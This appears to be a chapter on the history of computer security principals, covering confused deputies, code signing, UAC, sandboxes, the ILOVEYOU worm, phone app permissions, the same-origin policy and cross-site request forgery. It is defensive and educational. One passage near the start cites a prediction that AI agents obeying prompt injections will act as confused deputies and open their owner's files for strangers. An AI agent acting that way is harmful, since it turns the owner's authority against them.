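Hardy's example suggests a test that works on any system, whether it uses access control lists or capabilities. The test is to check, for each request, who chose the resource and whose authority opened it.

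| Request | Who chose the resource | Whose authority opened it |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler writes its statistics | Tymshare | Tymshare |
| The compiler writes over the billing file | The user | Tymshare |
| Ben's editor copies Ana's letter | Ben | Ana |
| The Unix command for making directories creates one | The user | The super-user |

When the answers differ, someone may be using authority that is not theirs. This is not always an attack. The Unix command, for example, is safe because it checks the caller's permission first. A difference shows where a program needs such a check, or where a capability could make the check unnecessary. The test does not detect a leak through a bill or the machine's performance, because the program does not open anything it shouldn't.

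Cross-site request forgery also misuses a user's authority, since one web site makes the user's browser send a request that relies on the user's login at another. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will create confused deputies much faster than people have, because an agent that follows a prompt injection lets a stranger choose which of its owner's files it opens.

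## Distrust of downloaded applications

The personal computer removed the main reason for protection on a time-sharing machine, the presence of other users. MS-DOS, which IBM sold with its first personal computer in 1981, let a running program write to any part of memory or the disk. According to Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*, Windows 3.1, 95, 98 and Me had no concept of a user with limited rights.

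Windows NT, a separate system that Microsoft released in 1993, had limited accounts, but few people at home used them. In *User Account Control*, a post on Microsoft's blog about building Windows 7, Fathi reported that in 2008 about 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights. Developers therefore assumed that their programs could change anything, and many programs failed for users with fewer rights. According to *A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities* (2005), an attacker who took over any program on such a machine controlled the whole system. Google Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for security flaws, also points out that before Windows Vista any process on a user's desktop could control another's windows by sending them messages.

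Running a program was less dangerous when most programs came from a shop or a friend. By 1996, the internet had exposed users to "pranksters, crackers, and business competitors", as Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (1996). A web page could deliver a program to anyone who opened it.

Designers responded in three ways. They used provenance to show users who made a program, consent prompts to ask users before a program did something risky, and reduced authority to limit what a program could do, regardless of who made it or whether the user trusted it.

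### Provenance

Microsoft's ActiveX let web pages include small programs called controls. When Internet Explorer opened such a page, it downloaded the control, loaded it into its own memory and ran it. A control in native machine code could do anything any other program on the computer could do. Microsoft's *Code Signing and Security on the Internet* admitted that a control could reformat the hard drive.

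In August 1996 Microsoft and VeriSign, a company that issues digital certificates, launched Authenticode, which lets a publisher sign a program:

1. The publisher proves its identity to VeriSign and buys a certificate. Microsoft (1996) gave the price as $20 for an individual and $400 for a company. The certificate ties the publisher's name to a public key, and only the publisher has the matching private key.
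2. The signing tool computes a digest, a short number that depends on every byte of the program, and signs it with the private key.
3. The tool attaches the signature and the certificate to the program.
4. The browser computes the digest again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If the two agree, nobody has altered the program since the publisher signed it, and the browser displays the publisher's name.

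Internet Explorer 3.0 refused unsigned controls by default. Users could choose a setting that asked them first, or one that accepted everything.

Microsoft's announcement promised protection against the spread of malicious code. Fred McLain, a programmer near Seattle, had already written a control called Internet Exploder that waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and switched off the computer. In August he signed it with an individual's certificate, and Authenticode correctly reported that it came from him. Microsoft then conceded in *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) that Authenticode "doesn't verify that software is free of bugs and malicious intent", and argued instead that users would know whom to hold responsible.

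VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate after several weeks of argument. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, this had little effect at first because Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check for revoked certificates. Version 3.0.1 added this check. Supporters of ActiveX said the system had worked, since VeriSign had identified the author of a hostile control and withdrawn his certificate. Opponents replied that McLain had been open about what he was doing, and that a less honest author could have quietly planted a virus.

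The opponents had the better argument. Accountability works only after the harm is done, and only if the evidence survives. O'Reilly pointed out that a signed control, once running, can erase or edit the record that would identify its author. Microsoft's *Signing and Marking ActiveX Controls* explained that Internet Explorer treated any control already on the machine as safe, even if nobody had ever signed it.

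The name on a certificate can be false. In 2001 VeriSign issued certificates in Microsoft's name to an impostor. Internet Explorer did not trust them automatically, even for users who had chosen to trust Microsoft's real certificates, but Microsoft warned that a careful user might still accept them. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security problems, added that the certificates contained no information about where to check for revocation, so browsers could not find out that VeriSign had revoked them.

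Windows also records which files came from the internet. Since a 2004 update to Windows XP, Internet Explorer has attached a note, known as the Mark of the Web, to each downloaded file, and Windows shows a warning when the user opens the file. The mark works for files that nobody has signed, but it contains no information about the author. It also disappears if the user copies the file to a memory stick whose format cannot store the mark.

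Provenance remains important in Windows. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026), Microsoft announced that Windows would move towards running only properly signed programs, services and drivers by default, with exceptions that users and administrators can grant. This makes anonymous malware harder to run, but a signed program can still do whatever its user can.

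### Consent

User Account Control (UAC) came with Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007. Microsoft wanted to tell people about changes to the whole system and to push developers into writing programs that did not need administrator rights. It works like this:

1. When an administrator logs in, Windows creates two tokens. A token is the record of a user's identity, groups and privileges that Windows attaches to a process. One of the two has full administrator privileges, and the other has only an ordinary user's.
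2. The programs the administrator starts normally get the ordinary token.
3. If a program needs more, as an installer does, Windows switches to a "secure desktop", a separate screen that other programs cannot imitate or click on, and asks for approval.
4. If the user agrees, Windows starts the program with the full token. Someone with an ordinary account has to enter an administrator's password or other credentials instead.

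Microsoft collected figures on the prompts from customers who volunteered to send data. Fathi published them for Vista's first months and for the period after its first major update, SP1. A session lasts from login to logout, up to 24 hours.

| | Early Vista | Later in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
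| Windows' own components among the 50 most frequent sources | 17 | 29 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

The fall in the number of programs that triggered prompts is the best evidence that UAC did some good. UAC gave developers a reason to stop requiring administrator rights, because their customers now saw a prompt whenever a program required them. Sessions with prompts also fell partly because, as Fathi noted, people install less software as a computer gets older.

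The approval rate is harder to interpret. Fathi worried that people were clicking out of habit, which is plausible, but careful people would also approve most prompts because they have usually just started the program themselves. A Microsoft laboratory study gives stronger evidence of a problem. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. With a new design that showed where the file came from and highlighted verified publishers, 83% could explain why the prompt appeared, though that is easier than recognising a malicious program.

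A UAC prompt can establish only that somebody clicked. The user knows which program requested permission but usually not what it will do next, and Google Project Zero notes that the program named in the prompt does not necessarily match the operation that follows. Prompts also appear only when a program requests administrator rights. If Ana runs a game that copies her letters to a stranger, the game needs only her ordinary rights, so Windows shows no prompt.

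Malware could also avoid the prompt. Both tokens belong to the same account, so a program with the ordinary token can change files and settings that the administrator's programs will later use. In Windows 7 Microsoft reduced the number of prompts by letting some of its own programs gain full rights without one, and attackers learned to misuse those programs. UACMe, a public collection of ways to avoid the prompt, listed 81 when Google Project Zero examined UAC's proposed successor. By then Microsoft had stopped treating UAC as a security boundary, meaning it did not promise to fix every bypass.

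The successor, Administrator protection, uses a separate hidden account for administrator work and always asks for approval. Google Project Zero found nine ways to bypass it during testing, and Microsoft fixed them all. One let an attacker change which location an administrator's program used as its C: drive, so that the program could load the attacker's files. Microsoft released the feature in an optional update in October 2025 but had switched it off by 1 December because of an application compatibility problem.

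Under Microsoft's 2026 plans, Windows would also ask for the user's consent when a program tries to use files, the camera or the microphone, as phones already do, and would let the user withdraw permission later. Ana's game would then need her permission to read her letters, but her decision would still depend on whether she understood the request.

### Reduced authority

Java, a programming language that Sun Microsystems released in 1995, let web pages include small programs called applets. The browser ran applets inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a simple computer. Before running an applet, the virtual machine checked that the applet's instructions could not reach memory outside their own data. When the applet tried to open a file or a network connection, Java's libraries decided whether to allow it. Under the original rules, an applet from the web could not read or write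 the user's files, and it could connect only to the server it came from.

This sandbox did not rely on the identity of an applet's author or on the user's judgement. However, it worked only for Java programs, and a mistake in the virtual machine or its libraries could let an applet escape. Researchers had found several such mistakes by 1996. Many useful programs also needed more access than the sandbox allowed. Microsoft presented Authenticode as the answer for those programs, and Sun and Netscape also planned to let signed applets leave the sandbox.

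Goldberg and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a sandbox for existing programs. Their threat model concerned helper applications, which a browser starts to display documents it cannot show itself. One of these, Ghostscript, displays documents written in PostScript, a full programming language. Older versions of Ghostscript let malicious documents read or write the user's files. Ghostscript's developers had no bad intentions, but anyone who could send a document might take control of the program.

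Their system, Janus, rests on the idea that a program can do little harm if it cannot make harmful requests to the operating system. It ran as an ordinary process on Solaris, a version of Unix, and used a facility meant for debugging to watch another program's system calls:

1. Janus reads a policy file. A line such as `path allow read,write /tmp/*` permits access to files in one directory.
2. It starts the helper in an empty directory, with cleaned-up settings and a limit on memory.
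3. When the helper makes a system call that needs checking, Solaris pauses it and wakes Janus.
4. Janus compares the call and its arguments with the policy. If several rules apply, the last one normally decides, and if no rule allows the call, Janus refuses it.
5. Solaris either completes the call or makes it fail. If the helper starts another process, a copy of Janus watches that process too.

In the sample policy, a helper could read a few shared files, work freely in its own directory, and make network connections only to the display. Because a program connected to the display could interfere with every other window, Janus gave the helper its own display inside a single window.

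The researchers tested speed by displaying seven documents in Ghostscript and playing nine films in a video player, running each file 50 times under Janus and 50 times without it. They found no significant slowdown. Janus did not check reads and writes, because it had already checked the opening of the file, so the most common calls ran at full speed. Janus had about 2,100 lines of code, compared with more than 60,000 for Ghostscript, which made it much easier to inspect, although the researchers said outside experts still needed to review it.

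In a 1998 lecture, Brewer, one of the four, described the goal as "safety not correctness". The program inside could be broken as long as it could not harm anything else. Janus could not check whether a document viewer displayed the right document, and a mistake in the policy file could still expose the user's files. Janus suited programs that need few privileges. Web browsers were harder to sandbox because they need their own files and wide network access. In *MAPbox*, Acharya and Raje described the same difficulty as a trade-off, in which a sandbox designed for one kind of program is easy to use but inflexible.

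Janus could not run on MS-DOS or Windows, which lacked the facilities it depended on. Windows Vista introduced a simpler mechanism called integrity levels. Each process has a level, usually low, medium, high or system, and so do files and other resources. The kernel compares the two levels before it consults a file's access-control list. By default, a process cannot change anything whose level is higher than its own, even if the list would allow it. Programs that a user starts normally run at medium, which is also the level of the user's files, and programs the user has approved through UAC run at high. Internet Explorer 7 ran at low on Vista, so an attacker who took it over could not overwrite Ana's letter, even though Ana owns it.

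This reverses the military rule against writing secrets to a lower level, because integrity levels protect files from damage rather than secrets from leaks. By default a low process can still read Ana's letter, and if it can also use the network, it can send the letter to somebody else. Most programs run at medium, and integrity levels don't protect them from each other.

Integrity levels also stop a process from sending most messages to the windows of a higher-level process, which closed the gap that Google Project Zero described. But programs that help disabled people use a computer have to control other programs' windows, so Windows makes an exception for them, called UI Access. Five of the nine ways around Administrator protection came from how Windows implemented that exception.

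### The ILOVEYOU worm

On 4 May 2000, people around the world received an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU" and an attachment called `LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs`. The `.vbs` ending marks a script, a program in text form that Windows runs directly. Windows hid this ending by default, so the attachment looked like a harmless text file. By the afternoon of 8 May, more than 650 sites had reported more than 500,000 affected computers to CERT/CC (2000).

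Windows checked which user the script was running as and granted its requests, so the script did not exploit a flaw in the kernel. The table, based on the description in Bishop's *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm* (2000), compares what happened on a typical machine with what would have happened if the script had run with only an ordinary user's token, as under UAC, or in a sandbox like Janus.

| What the script did | Authority it used | With the ordinary token | In a strict sandbox |
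|---|---|---|---|
| Copied itself to the root and system folders and set itself to start with Windows | Administrator's | Refused | Refused |
| Changed the browser's start page so that it would download a password stealer | User's | Allowed | Refused |
| Sent itself through Outlook to everyone in the user's address books | User's | Allowed, but see below | Refused |
| Replaced scripts and pictures with copies of itself, on local and network drives | User's, or administrator's for other people's files | Allowed for the user's own files | Refused |

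UAC would probably have stopped this worm from spreading by email, but only by luck. The script attached the copy of itself that it had saved in the root folder. Without administrator rights it could not have saved that copy, and because it was written to continue after any error, it would have sent its emails with nothing attached. The worm could have avoided this problem by saving the copy in one of the user's own folders. UAC would not have saved the pictures. Windows shows a UAC prompt when a program is started with administrator rights. The script would have started without them, so Windows would have refused to let it save the copy in the root folder and would not have shown a prompt.

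Other kinds of consent would have done little good, since recipients had already chosen to open the attachment. The worm could also spread as a web page through a chat program. The browser asked for permission before running that version, so the page included instructions to press "YES" to enable ActiveX.

Provenance would have helped only if the system had strictly refused to run unsigned scripts. As information for the user, provenance was misleading. The email did come from a friend's account, and CERT/CC noted that most recipients would recognise the sender, but the friend had not written the script and did not know that the computer had sent it. Filters that looked for the subject line failed as soon as people sent out variants, including one that claimed to be an invoice for a Mother's Day present costing about $300.

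A sandbox would have stopped the worm by blocking it from opening the address book or replacing files, since displaying a love letter requires neither. Integrity levels could have protected the pictures only if Windows had run the attachment at low integrity, but Vista ran attachments opened from Outlook at medium integrity.

Bishop did not think that switching to another system was the answer. The worm could not run on Unix, which had no interpreter for its language, but he argued that somebody could write an equally harmful one there. A Unix worm could not have added itself to the system's startup files without super-user rights, but it could have added itself to the user's own login files.

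He was also cautious about sandboxes, because some programs that arrive over the network, such as system updates, legitimately need to change the system. He proposed combining sandboxing with signatures. A program would run safely in the tightest sandbox unless it was signed and its certificate listed exceptions, such as permission to change particular files. But the signer has to work out in advance what each program needs, and the user has to trust the signer to get it right.

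## The application as principal on phones

Bishop wanted every program to run in a tight sandbox unless its signer had listed exceptions. The iPhone and Android phones, which both opened to outside developers in 2008, work roughly this way. Each app starts with access to little beyond its own files. Its developer signs it together with a list of what else it may need, and the user approves or refuses the sensitive items. Apple and Microsoft later tried to bring this model to desktop computers.

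### A user number for each app

Most phones have one user, so Android's designers could use the Unix user number to tell apps apart. Android assigns every app a unique user ID, or UID, and runs it in its own process, as the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains. Suppose Ana's phone assigns 10057 to a game and 10058 to a mail app. Her letters are in files owned by 10058. If the game tries to open them, the kernel runs the same check as for Ben's ledger and refuses. On a laptop, both programs would run under Ana's own number, so the game could read the letters.

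*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer et al., 2019) explains the reason for the change. On a desktop, an attacker often doesn't need to break any security boundary, because ransomware can encrypt every file that the user's account can change. On Android, such a program could damage only its own files and whatever its permissions let it reach.

The kernel enforces Android's sandbox, so unlike Java's, it works for apps written in any language. Android still has to separate people who share a tablet. Since version 4, it has given each app a number between 10,000 and 19,999 and added a different multiple of 100,000 for each additional person, so the resulting number identifies both the person and the app.

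Android inherited the weaknesses of Unix permissions too. An app could carelessly let every other app read its files, and a process running as the super-user had almost no restrictions. Android 5 therefore used SELinux labels to separate apps from the system. Since Android 9, each app written for that version or a later one has had its own SELinux sandbox and can no longer open its files to everyone. Android 8 added a filter that limits which system calls an app can make, much as Janus did. One deliberate gap remains, because the Android Open Source Project's *9.2. UID and Process Isolation*, a rule for phone makers, allows several apps to run under one user ID if their developers have signed and built them for it.

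### The iPhone's sandbox

The iPhone reaches a similar result without separate user numbers. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, all apps from outside developers run as the same user, "mobile". Unix permission checks cannot distinguish them, so a sandbox keeps each app out of the others' files. When the user installs an app, the system gives it its own home directory at a random location. The app can reach anything else only through services the system provides.

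Entitlements control which of those services an app may use. An entitlement is a name-value pair in the signed app, so nobody can change it without breaking the signature. Apple's own system programs also use entitlements, so a program that needs a single special power can have an entitlement for it instead of running as the super-user.

Apple also reviews apps before it offers them in its store. *Android Security Permissions* (2012) contrasts Apple's tight rules on security and content with Google's approach at the time, which was to make basic checks, delete bad apps afterwards and remove them remotely from phones. Google has since tightened its rules, but Android's designers still intend the sandbox to contain an app that nobody has vetted, which matters because users can install apps from outside Google's store.

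### How an app reads the contacts

Suppose Ana's game has a button for inviting friends, and the developer wants it to use her address book. On a current Android phone this works as follows:

1. The developer lists the permission `READ_CONTACTS` in the manifest, a file inside the app that declares what it may request. An app cannot obtain a permission that its manifest leaves out.
2. Ana installs the game. Android gives it the number 10057 but no access to her contacts.
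3. Ana taps the button. The game requests the permission, and Android displays its own box asking her to allow or refuse.
4. She allows it, and Android records in a central file that 10057 holds the permission.
5. The game sends a query to the contacts provider, a separate program that keeps the address book. Android's message system attaches the sender's number, which the game cannot forge, as in Lampson's design of 1971.
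6. The provider checks whether 10057 holds the permission. If it does, the provider returns the contacts.

The kernel blocks the game from the address book's files and identifies the calling app to the contacts provider. The contacts provider makes the decision in step 6, so it belongs to the trusted computing base. A few permissions work differently. For example, the kernel enforces the permission to use the internet.

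Once Ana has agreed, every part of the game, including any built-in advertising code, can read her whole address book. The game has less ambient authority than a desktop program but still has some, because its requests no longer have to relate to inviting a friend.

Not every permission involves a question. Mayrhofer and colleagues sort them into five classes:

| Class | How an app gets the permission | Example |
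|---|---|---|
| Normal | Android grants it at installation without asking | Changing the wallpaper |
| Runtime | The app requests it while running, and the user decides | Reading contacts |
| Special access | The user has to switch it on in the phone's settings | Reading other apps' notifications |
| Privileged | The phone's maker grants it to an app that comes with the phone | Billing through the mobile operator |
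| Signature | Android grants it to software signed with the same key as the component that defines it | Configuring the network |

### From installation to first use

Until Android 6, released in 2015, Ana would have decided before opening the game. Android listed everything the app requested, and she could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether that list helped anyone. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop. Without revealing that they studied security, the interviewers asked each person to find and install a coupon app on their own phone, then asked what the last screen had contained.

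Of the 24 people whose results counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten knew the screen listed them but had not looked, and ten did not know the list existed. The sample is small, but a similar share of the survey respondents (17.5%) reported looking at permissions the last time they installed an app.

Few people understood the list. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict. Of the 86 people asked about `READ_CONTACTS`, 52 knew that it let an app read their contacts, but only 11 picked exactly the right answers, because the permission also covered call history. In the interviews, none of the 11 people who had an app with this permission could explain it fully, and one thought it gave access to his passwords because Android listed it under "Personal information".

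Felt and colleagues found that two of the 25 people they interviewed paid attention to permissions, understood them and had cancelled an installation because of them. They suggested that a few such experts might protect other users by writing reviews. They also advised that, until people understood permissions better, users should not be able to refuse them individually.

Android 6 did that, requiring apps to request sensitive permissions while running and letting users refuse one and keep the app. The evidence for the advice came from a screen that didn't explain why an app wanted a permission, a fault Felt and colleagues had pointed out themselves. A request that appears just after Ana taps "invite a friend" is easier to judge.

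The iPhone already asked users for permission the first time an app tried to use their location, contacts or photos. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) showed what this method misses. For the study, 36 people spent a week using, as their main phones, devices with a version of Android 4.1 modified to record every request for a permission-protected resource. The phones recorded 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of them the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. Apps mostly worked out people's location from mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks, so the phone showed its GPS icon for only 0.04% of location requests.

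The phones also took screenshots during a random sample of the apps' sensitive requests. At the end of the week the researchers showed participants their screenshots, told them what the app had requested and asked whether they would have prevented it. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 149 of 423, or 35%. One said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Participants objected to 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% from apps they could not.

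These figures are based on what people said afterwards, when refusing had no consequences for them. Some of the requests may have been necessary, and people had correctly guessed what the app was requesting in only 24% of the cases where they wanted to block it. But the finding about hidden requests does not depend on their opinions. Ana may allow the game to use her location when she is looking for nearby players and never learn that it keeps checking it all night.

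Asking every time would not work either, because each person would face 213 prompts an hour for just the 12 kinds of permission that earlier researchers had thought worth asking about. Wijesekera and colleagues proposed that the phone predict when a person would object, based on the app, whether it was visible and the person's earlier answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.7 with the screen on and 0.8 with it off. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) developed the idea into a model that prompts the user again only when the circumstances have changed.

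Android took a simpler approach. Android 10 let users allow location access only while they are using the app. Android 11 extended this option to the camera and microphone and added one-time permissions. Ana can therefore stop the game from checking at night without the phone having to predict anything.

### Three parties have to agree

Where Unix leaves a file's permissions to its owner, Mayrhofer and colleagues' first rule for Android is that an action needs the agreement of the user, the developers of the apps involved and the platform, meaning Android itself. Suppose Ana sends a picture from a photo app to a chat app:

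- The photo app's developer agrees by writing the app so that it offers pictures for sharing.
- Ana agrees by choosing the chat app from a list.
- The chat app's developer agrees by writing the app so that it accepts pictures.
- Android agrees by carrying out the transfer, and it makes sure that the chat app can reach only that picture.

On Android, users agree by granting permissions, developers control their apps' files through Unix permissions, and the platform sets SELinux rules that neither users nor developers can relax. The developer's signature prevents anyone else, including the store, from changing the app and so agreeing on the developer's behalf. Android accepts whatever key signed the app at first install, so the signature shows that an update comes from the same developer but not who that developer is.

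The rule takes power away from the user. Ana cannot open her banking app's private files, although they are about her money, unless the bank's developers provide a way. But a fraudster who persuades her to install a game cannot persuade her to let it read those files, because she cannot grant that access. Mayrhofer and colleagues consider this an immediate benefit to users, and they are probably right for people who are not experts. The rule is a drawback for someone who wants to inspect what an app has stored about them.

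The platform is also one of the parties, even though it enforces the rules between them. Mayrhofer and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but reply that Android's many components restrain one another. The component that decodes video, for instance, cannot open a file without the user's permission, even when an app asks it to. They concede that some components still have too much power. These restraints limit a faulty component, but not Google or a phone maker, who decide what all the components do.

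### When one app acts for another

A permission check identifies which app made a request, but not whether that app was acting for another. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) describes how an app without a permission can get a second app that has it to perform the protected action. The second app is a confused deputy whose authority comes from the user's grant.

Their clearest example is the Settings app in Android 2.2. When someone pressed the Wi-Fi button, the part of Settings that drew the screen sent a message to another part, which switched Wi-Fi on or off. That second part accepted such messages from any app, so a game with no permissions could switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS tracking on and off. As in Hardy's story, the game could use another program's authority to do something it had no permission to do itself.

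The researchers examined 872 apps and found that 320 of them (37%) were at risk, meaning that they held sensitive permissions and had a part that other apps could reach in the background. This does not prove that anyone could misuse them, so the researchers looked more closely at the 16 apps that came with every phone. Eleven were at risk, and five contained 15 flaws that the researchers used in working attacks without showing the user anything. Their search tool missed some kinds of path through a program, so there were probably more flaws.

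Developers could have made their apps check who was calling, but in a random sample of 50 apps with exposed components, only one made this check at run time to protect a background component. Developers had little reason to add such checks because the harm falls on the phone's owner, not on the app that an attacker misuses.

Felt and colleagues therefore proposed IPC Inspection, in which the operating system does the checking. When an app receives a message from another app, it keeps only the permissions that both hold. Suppose a messaging app may send texts and read contacts, and the game may only read contacts. After receiving the game's message, the messaging app can still read contacts but cannot send texts. Passing the message through a third app would leave the messaging app with no more permissions than if the game had sent it directly. The system starts a second copy of the messaging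 app to handle the game's request, so that the copy Ana is using keeps all its permissions.

IPC Inspection stopped every attack Felt and colleagues had found. But it also stops an app from asking another app to do something it lacks permission to do itself, which is often the reason for asking. Developers would respond by requesting more permissions than their own apps needed, so the researchers suggested asking the user in such cases. IPC Inspection ignores replies, so an app can still act on a malicious reply to its own request. It also doesn't stop an app from reading the contacts legitimately and then giving them away. Felt and colleagues considered capabilities too, but rejected them because a badly written app could use its own capability when it should use its caller's.

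### Choosing a photo as permission

Under the permission system, Ana does one thing to get her task done and another to authorise it. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, proposed combining the two. In their prototype, an app that needs a photo works like this:

1. The app places a "choose content" button on its screen. The button belongs to the system, and the app can neither draw on it nor press it.
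2. The user presses the button. The system ignores the press unless the whole button has been visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an app cannot slip it under a moving finger.
3. The system opens a window with pictures from the apps that store them. The app that wants a photo cannot see into this window.
4. The user picks a picture, and the system hands over that picture and nothing else.

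Ana is never asked for permission, so she cannot get into the habit of agreeing without reading. Choosing a file also grants the right to use it, as when a Unix shell hands a program an open file.

To find out how many apps could work this way, the researchers went through the menus of 100 popular Android apps. They found 143 uses of protected resources, and 89 of these (62%) directly followed a user action and needed access only once or for one session. Apps read contacts in 24 cases, of which 18 were of this kind and only two needed permanent access. By the researchers' count, only five of the 100 apps would have needed permanent access to anything if apps could also schedule regular tasks such as backups. Android at the time gave every app permanent access to whatever its manifest listed.

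People seem to expect the stricter arrangement. In a survey of 186 people, most believed that an app could not, and should not be able to, use the camera until they pressed the camera button. Most respondents were men, so the sample was not typical of phone users. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, a later study, also concluded that a separate permission dialog may be unnecessary where apps mostly use a resource after a user's action. It recommended a different kind of authorisation for background use.

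A malicious developer can still trick people into granting access. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game of noughts and crosses in which each circle is the system's button for sharing a location. They concede that such tricks may be easier to design with buttons than with prompts. They prefer buttons because people learn to click through prompts, and because a button gives an app access only when the user's task needs it. Disguising a button also shows clear intent to deceive and exposes the developer to legal action, whereas the intent behind an app that requests unnecessary permanent access is harder to judge. The method does not control what an app does with a photo after receiving it.

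Android has been moving towards this design. In *Contact Picker* (2026), Walker, a product manager at Google, writes that the broad contacts permission often gave apps more data than they needed. With the new picker in Android 17, Ana chooses the friend she wants to invite, and her game needs no permission. According to The Hacker News (2026), an app can request particular details, such as phone numbers, instead of the whole record. Android Authority adds that the access is temporary. Google has also introduced a location button.

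The picker replaces the old permission only if developers use it. Google is therefore changing its store rules so that an app needing the full contact list will have to justify this in a declaration (Android Developers Blog, 2026). The rule covers apps written for Android 17 or later. According to the developer guide *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor* (robingenz, 2026), it takes effect on 27 January 2027. The rule applies only to Google's store and the permission still exists, so an app that Ana installs from elsewhere can request it without a declaration.

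### Apps with a fixed purpose

These mechanisms all assume that an app has a fixed purpose, which its developer can declare in advance. The manifest is part of the app, and the developer writes it before knowing who will use the app or what for. Google's new rule allows full access to contacts only if the app's "core functionality" needs it, and a reviewer can apply that test only if the app has an identifiable core function.

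Users reason the same way. In the 2015 study, participants thought that 79 of the 149 requests they wanted to block were unrelated to the app's purpose, and that 195 of the 274 they would have allowed were necessary for it. By this reasoning, a weather app may have Ana's location but an alarm clock may not, because people know what each app is for.

The assumption suits most apps, as Roesner and colleagues' count suggests. It fits less well where the user decides what the program is for. A replacement home screen may display messages and calendar entries, so it needs permanent access to both. An assistant that acts inside other apps might need any permission on the phone, depending on the request. A web browser's developer cannot know which sites people will visit or what those sites will do. Android gives the browser a single user number, which keeps other apps away from its files but cannot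 separate a bank's page from an untrusted page in the next tab.

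## The web origin as principal in the browser

A web browser runs programs from people its user has never heard of. Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that the browser downloads and runs when the page opens, usually without asking the user. On Ana's laptop, her bank's scripts and a stranger's scripts run under her account, so the operating system cannot distinguish between them.

This mattered less when people used browsers to read one static page after another. *The Multi-Principal OS Construction of the Gazelle Web Browser* (Wang, Grier and colleagues, 2009) describes how sites grew into applications that combine content from several sources on one page. The browser now had much the same job as a time-sharing system, but web sites shared it instead of people. It had to determine which site was making a request and whether to grant it.

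### The same-origin policy

Under the same-origin policy, a script can read or change another page only if both have the same origin, meaning the same scheme, host name and port number. According to the Wikipedia article *Same-origin policy*, the idea dates to Netscape Navigator 2 in 1995. Browser makers developed the policy piecemeal, and Barth (2011) set out its principles in *The Web Origin Concept*, an internet standard (RFC 6454).

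Suppose Ana has her bank's page open at `https://bank.example/accounts`. The table shows whether a script on each of four other pages could read it.

| Address of the other page | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://bank.example/help` | Yes | Only the path differs, and the path is not part of the origin |
| `http://bank.example/accounts` | No | The scheme is http, not https |
| `https://www.bank.example/accounts` | No | The host name is different |
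| `https://bank.example:8443/accounts` | No | The port is 8443, and https uses 443 unless the address gives another |

The scheme matters because http does not encrypt pages. Someone on Ana's network could alter a page from `http://bank.example` before it reaches her, and without this rule the altered page could read her real accounts.

Barth uses a university to illustrate the role of the host name. Students publish pages under `https://example.edu/~student/`, and the grading system runs at `https://grades.example.edu/`. Because the hosts differ, a student's script cannot read the grades. But all the students' pages share one origin, so they can interfere with each other. Making every address its own principal would prevent that but would be awkward for developers, because most web applications consist of many pages and files that work together. Barth considered the scope of an origin partly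 an accident of history.

The same-origin policy mainly restricts reading data from other origins. A page may display another origin's images, show another origin's page in a frame, and run scripts from any origin. It may also send information to any origin, for example through a link or a form. A site can explicitly allow other origins to read its data.

A script loaded from elsewhere runs with the authority of the page that loads it. If the bank uses another company's script to draw charts, that script can do anything on the bank's pages that the bank's own scripts can. Attackers exploit this rule in cross-site scripting. They find a site that displays visitors' comments carelessly and post a comment containing a script, which the browser then runs as part of the site. Barth traces this weakness to ambient authority, in which the browser gives a script the full authority of its page's origin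 instead of only the objects it needs.

### Cookies and cross-site request forgery

After Ana logs in, the bank gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her session. The browser stores it and attaches it to later requests to the bank, so she does not have to enter her password for every page. Cookies are older than the modern idea of an origin and follow different boundaries. For instance, the http and https versions of a site share cookies unless the site marks a cookie as secure.

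Traditionally, the browser attaches the cookie because of where a request is going, whichever page caused it. This makes the cookie a form of ambient authority, like the user number that the Unix kernel checks when a program opens a file. An attacker can use it in a cross-site request forgery:

1. Ana logs in to her bank, and her browser stores the bank's cookie.
2. Without logging out, she opens a stranger's page in another tab.
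3. The page contains an invisible form addressed to the bank's transfer service, with the stranger's account number already filled in. A script submits the form, which the same-origin policy allows.
4. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, because the request is going to the bank.
5. The bank finds a valid session and transfers the money.
6. The bank's reply reaches the browser. The stranger's page cannot read it, but it does not need to.

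The browser is a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler was, because it used Ana's authority to request a transfer that the stranger chose. The bank's check worked correctly. The cookie shows that the request came from Ana's browser, but not which page was responsible.

Browsers could prevent the attack by blocking every request from one origin to another, but then, as Barth pointed out, nobody could follow a link to another site. The usual defences instead help the bank tell where a request came from. The bank can put a long random number, called a token, in its own transfer form and refuse any request without it. The stranger's page cannot supply the token, because the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the bank's form. Browsers can also add a header naming the origin that caused the request. A site can mark a cookie so that the browser leaves it out of requests that come from other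 sites.

### From checks inside the browser to separate processes

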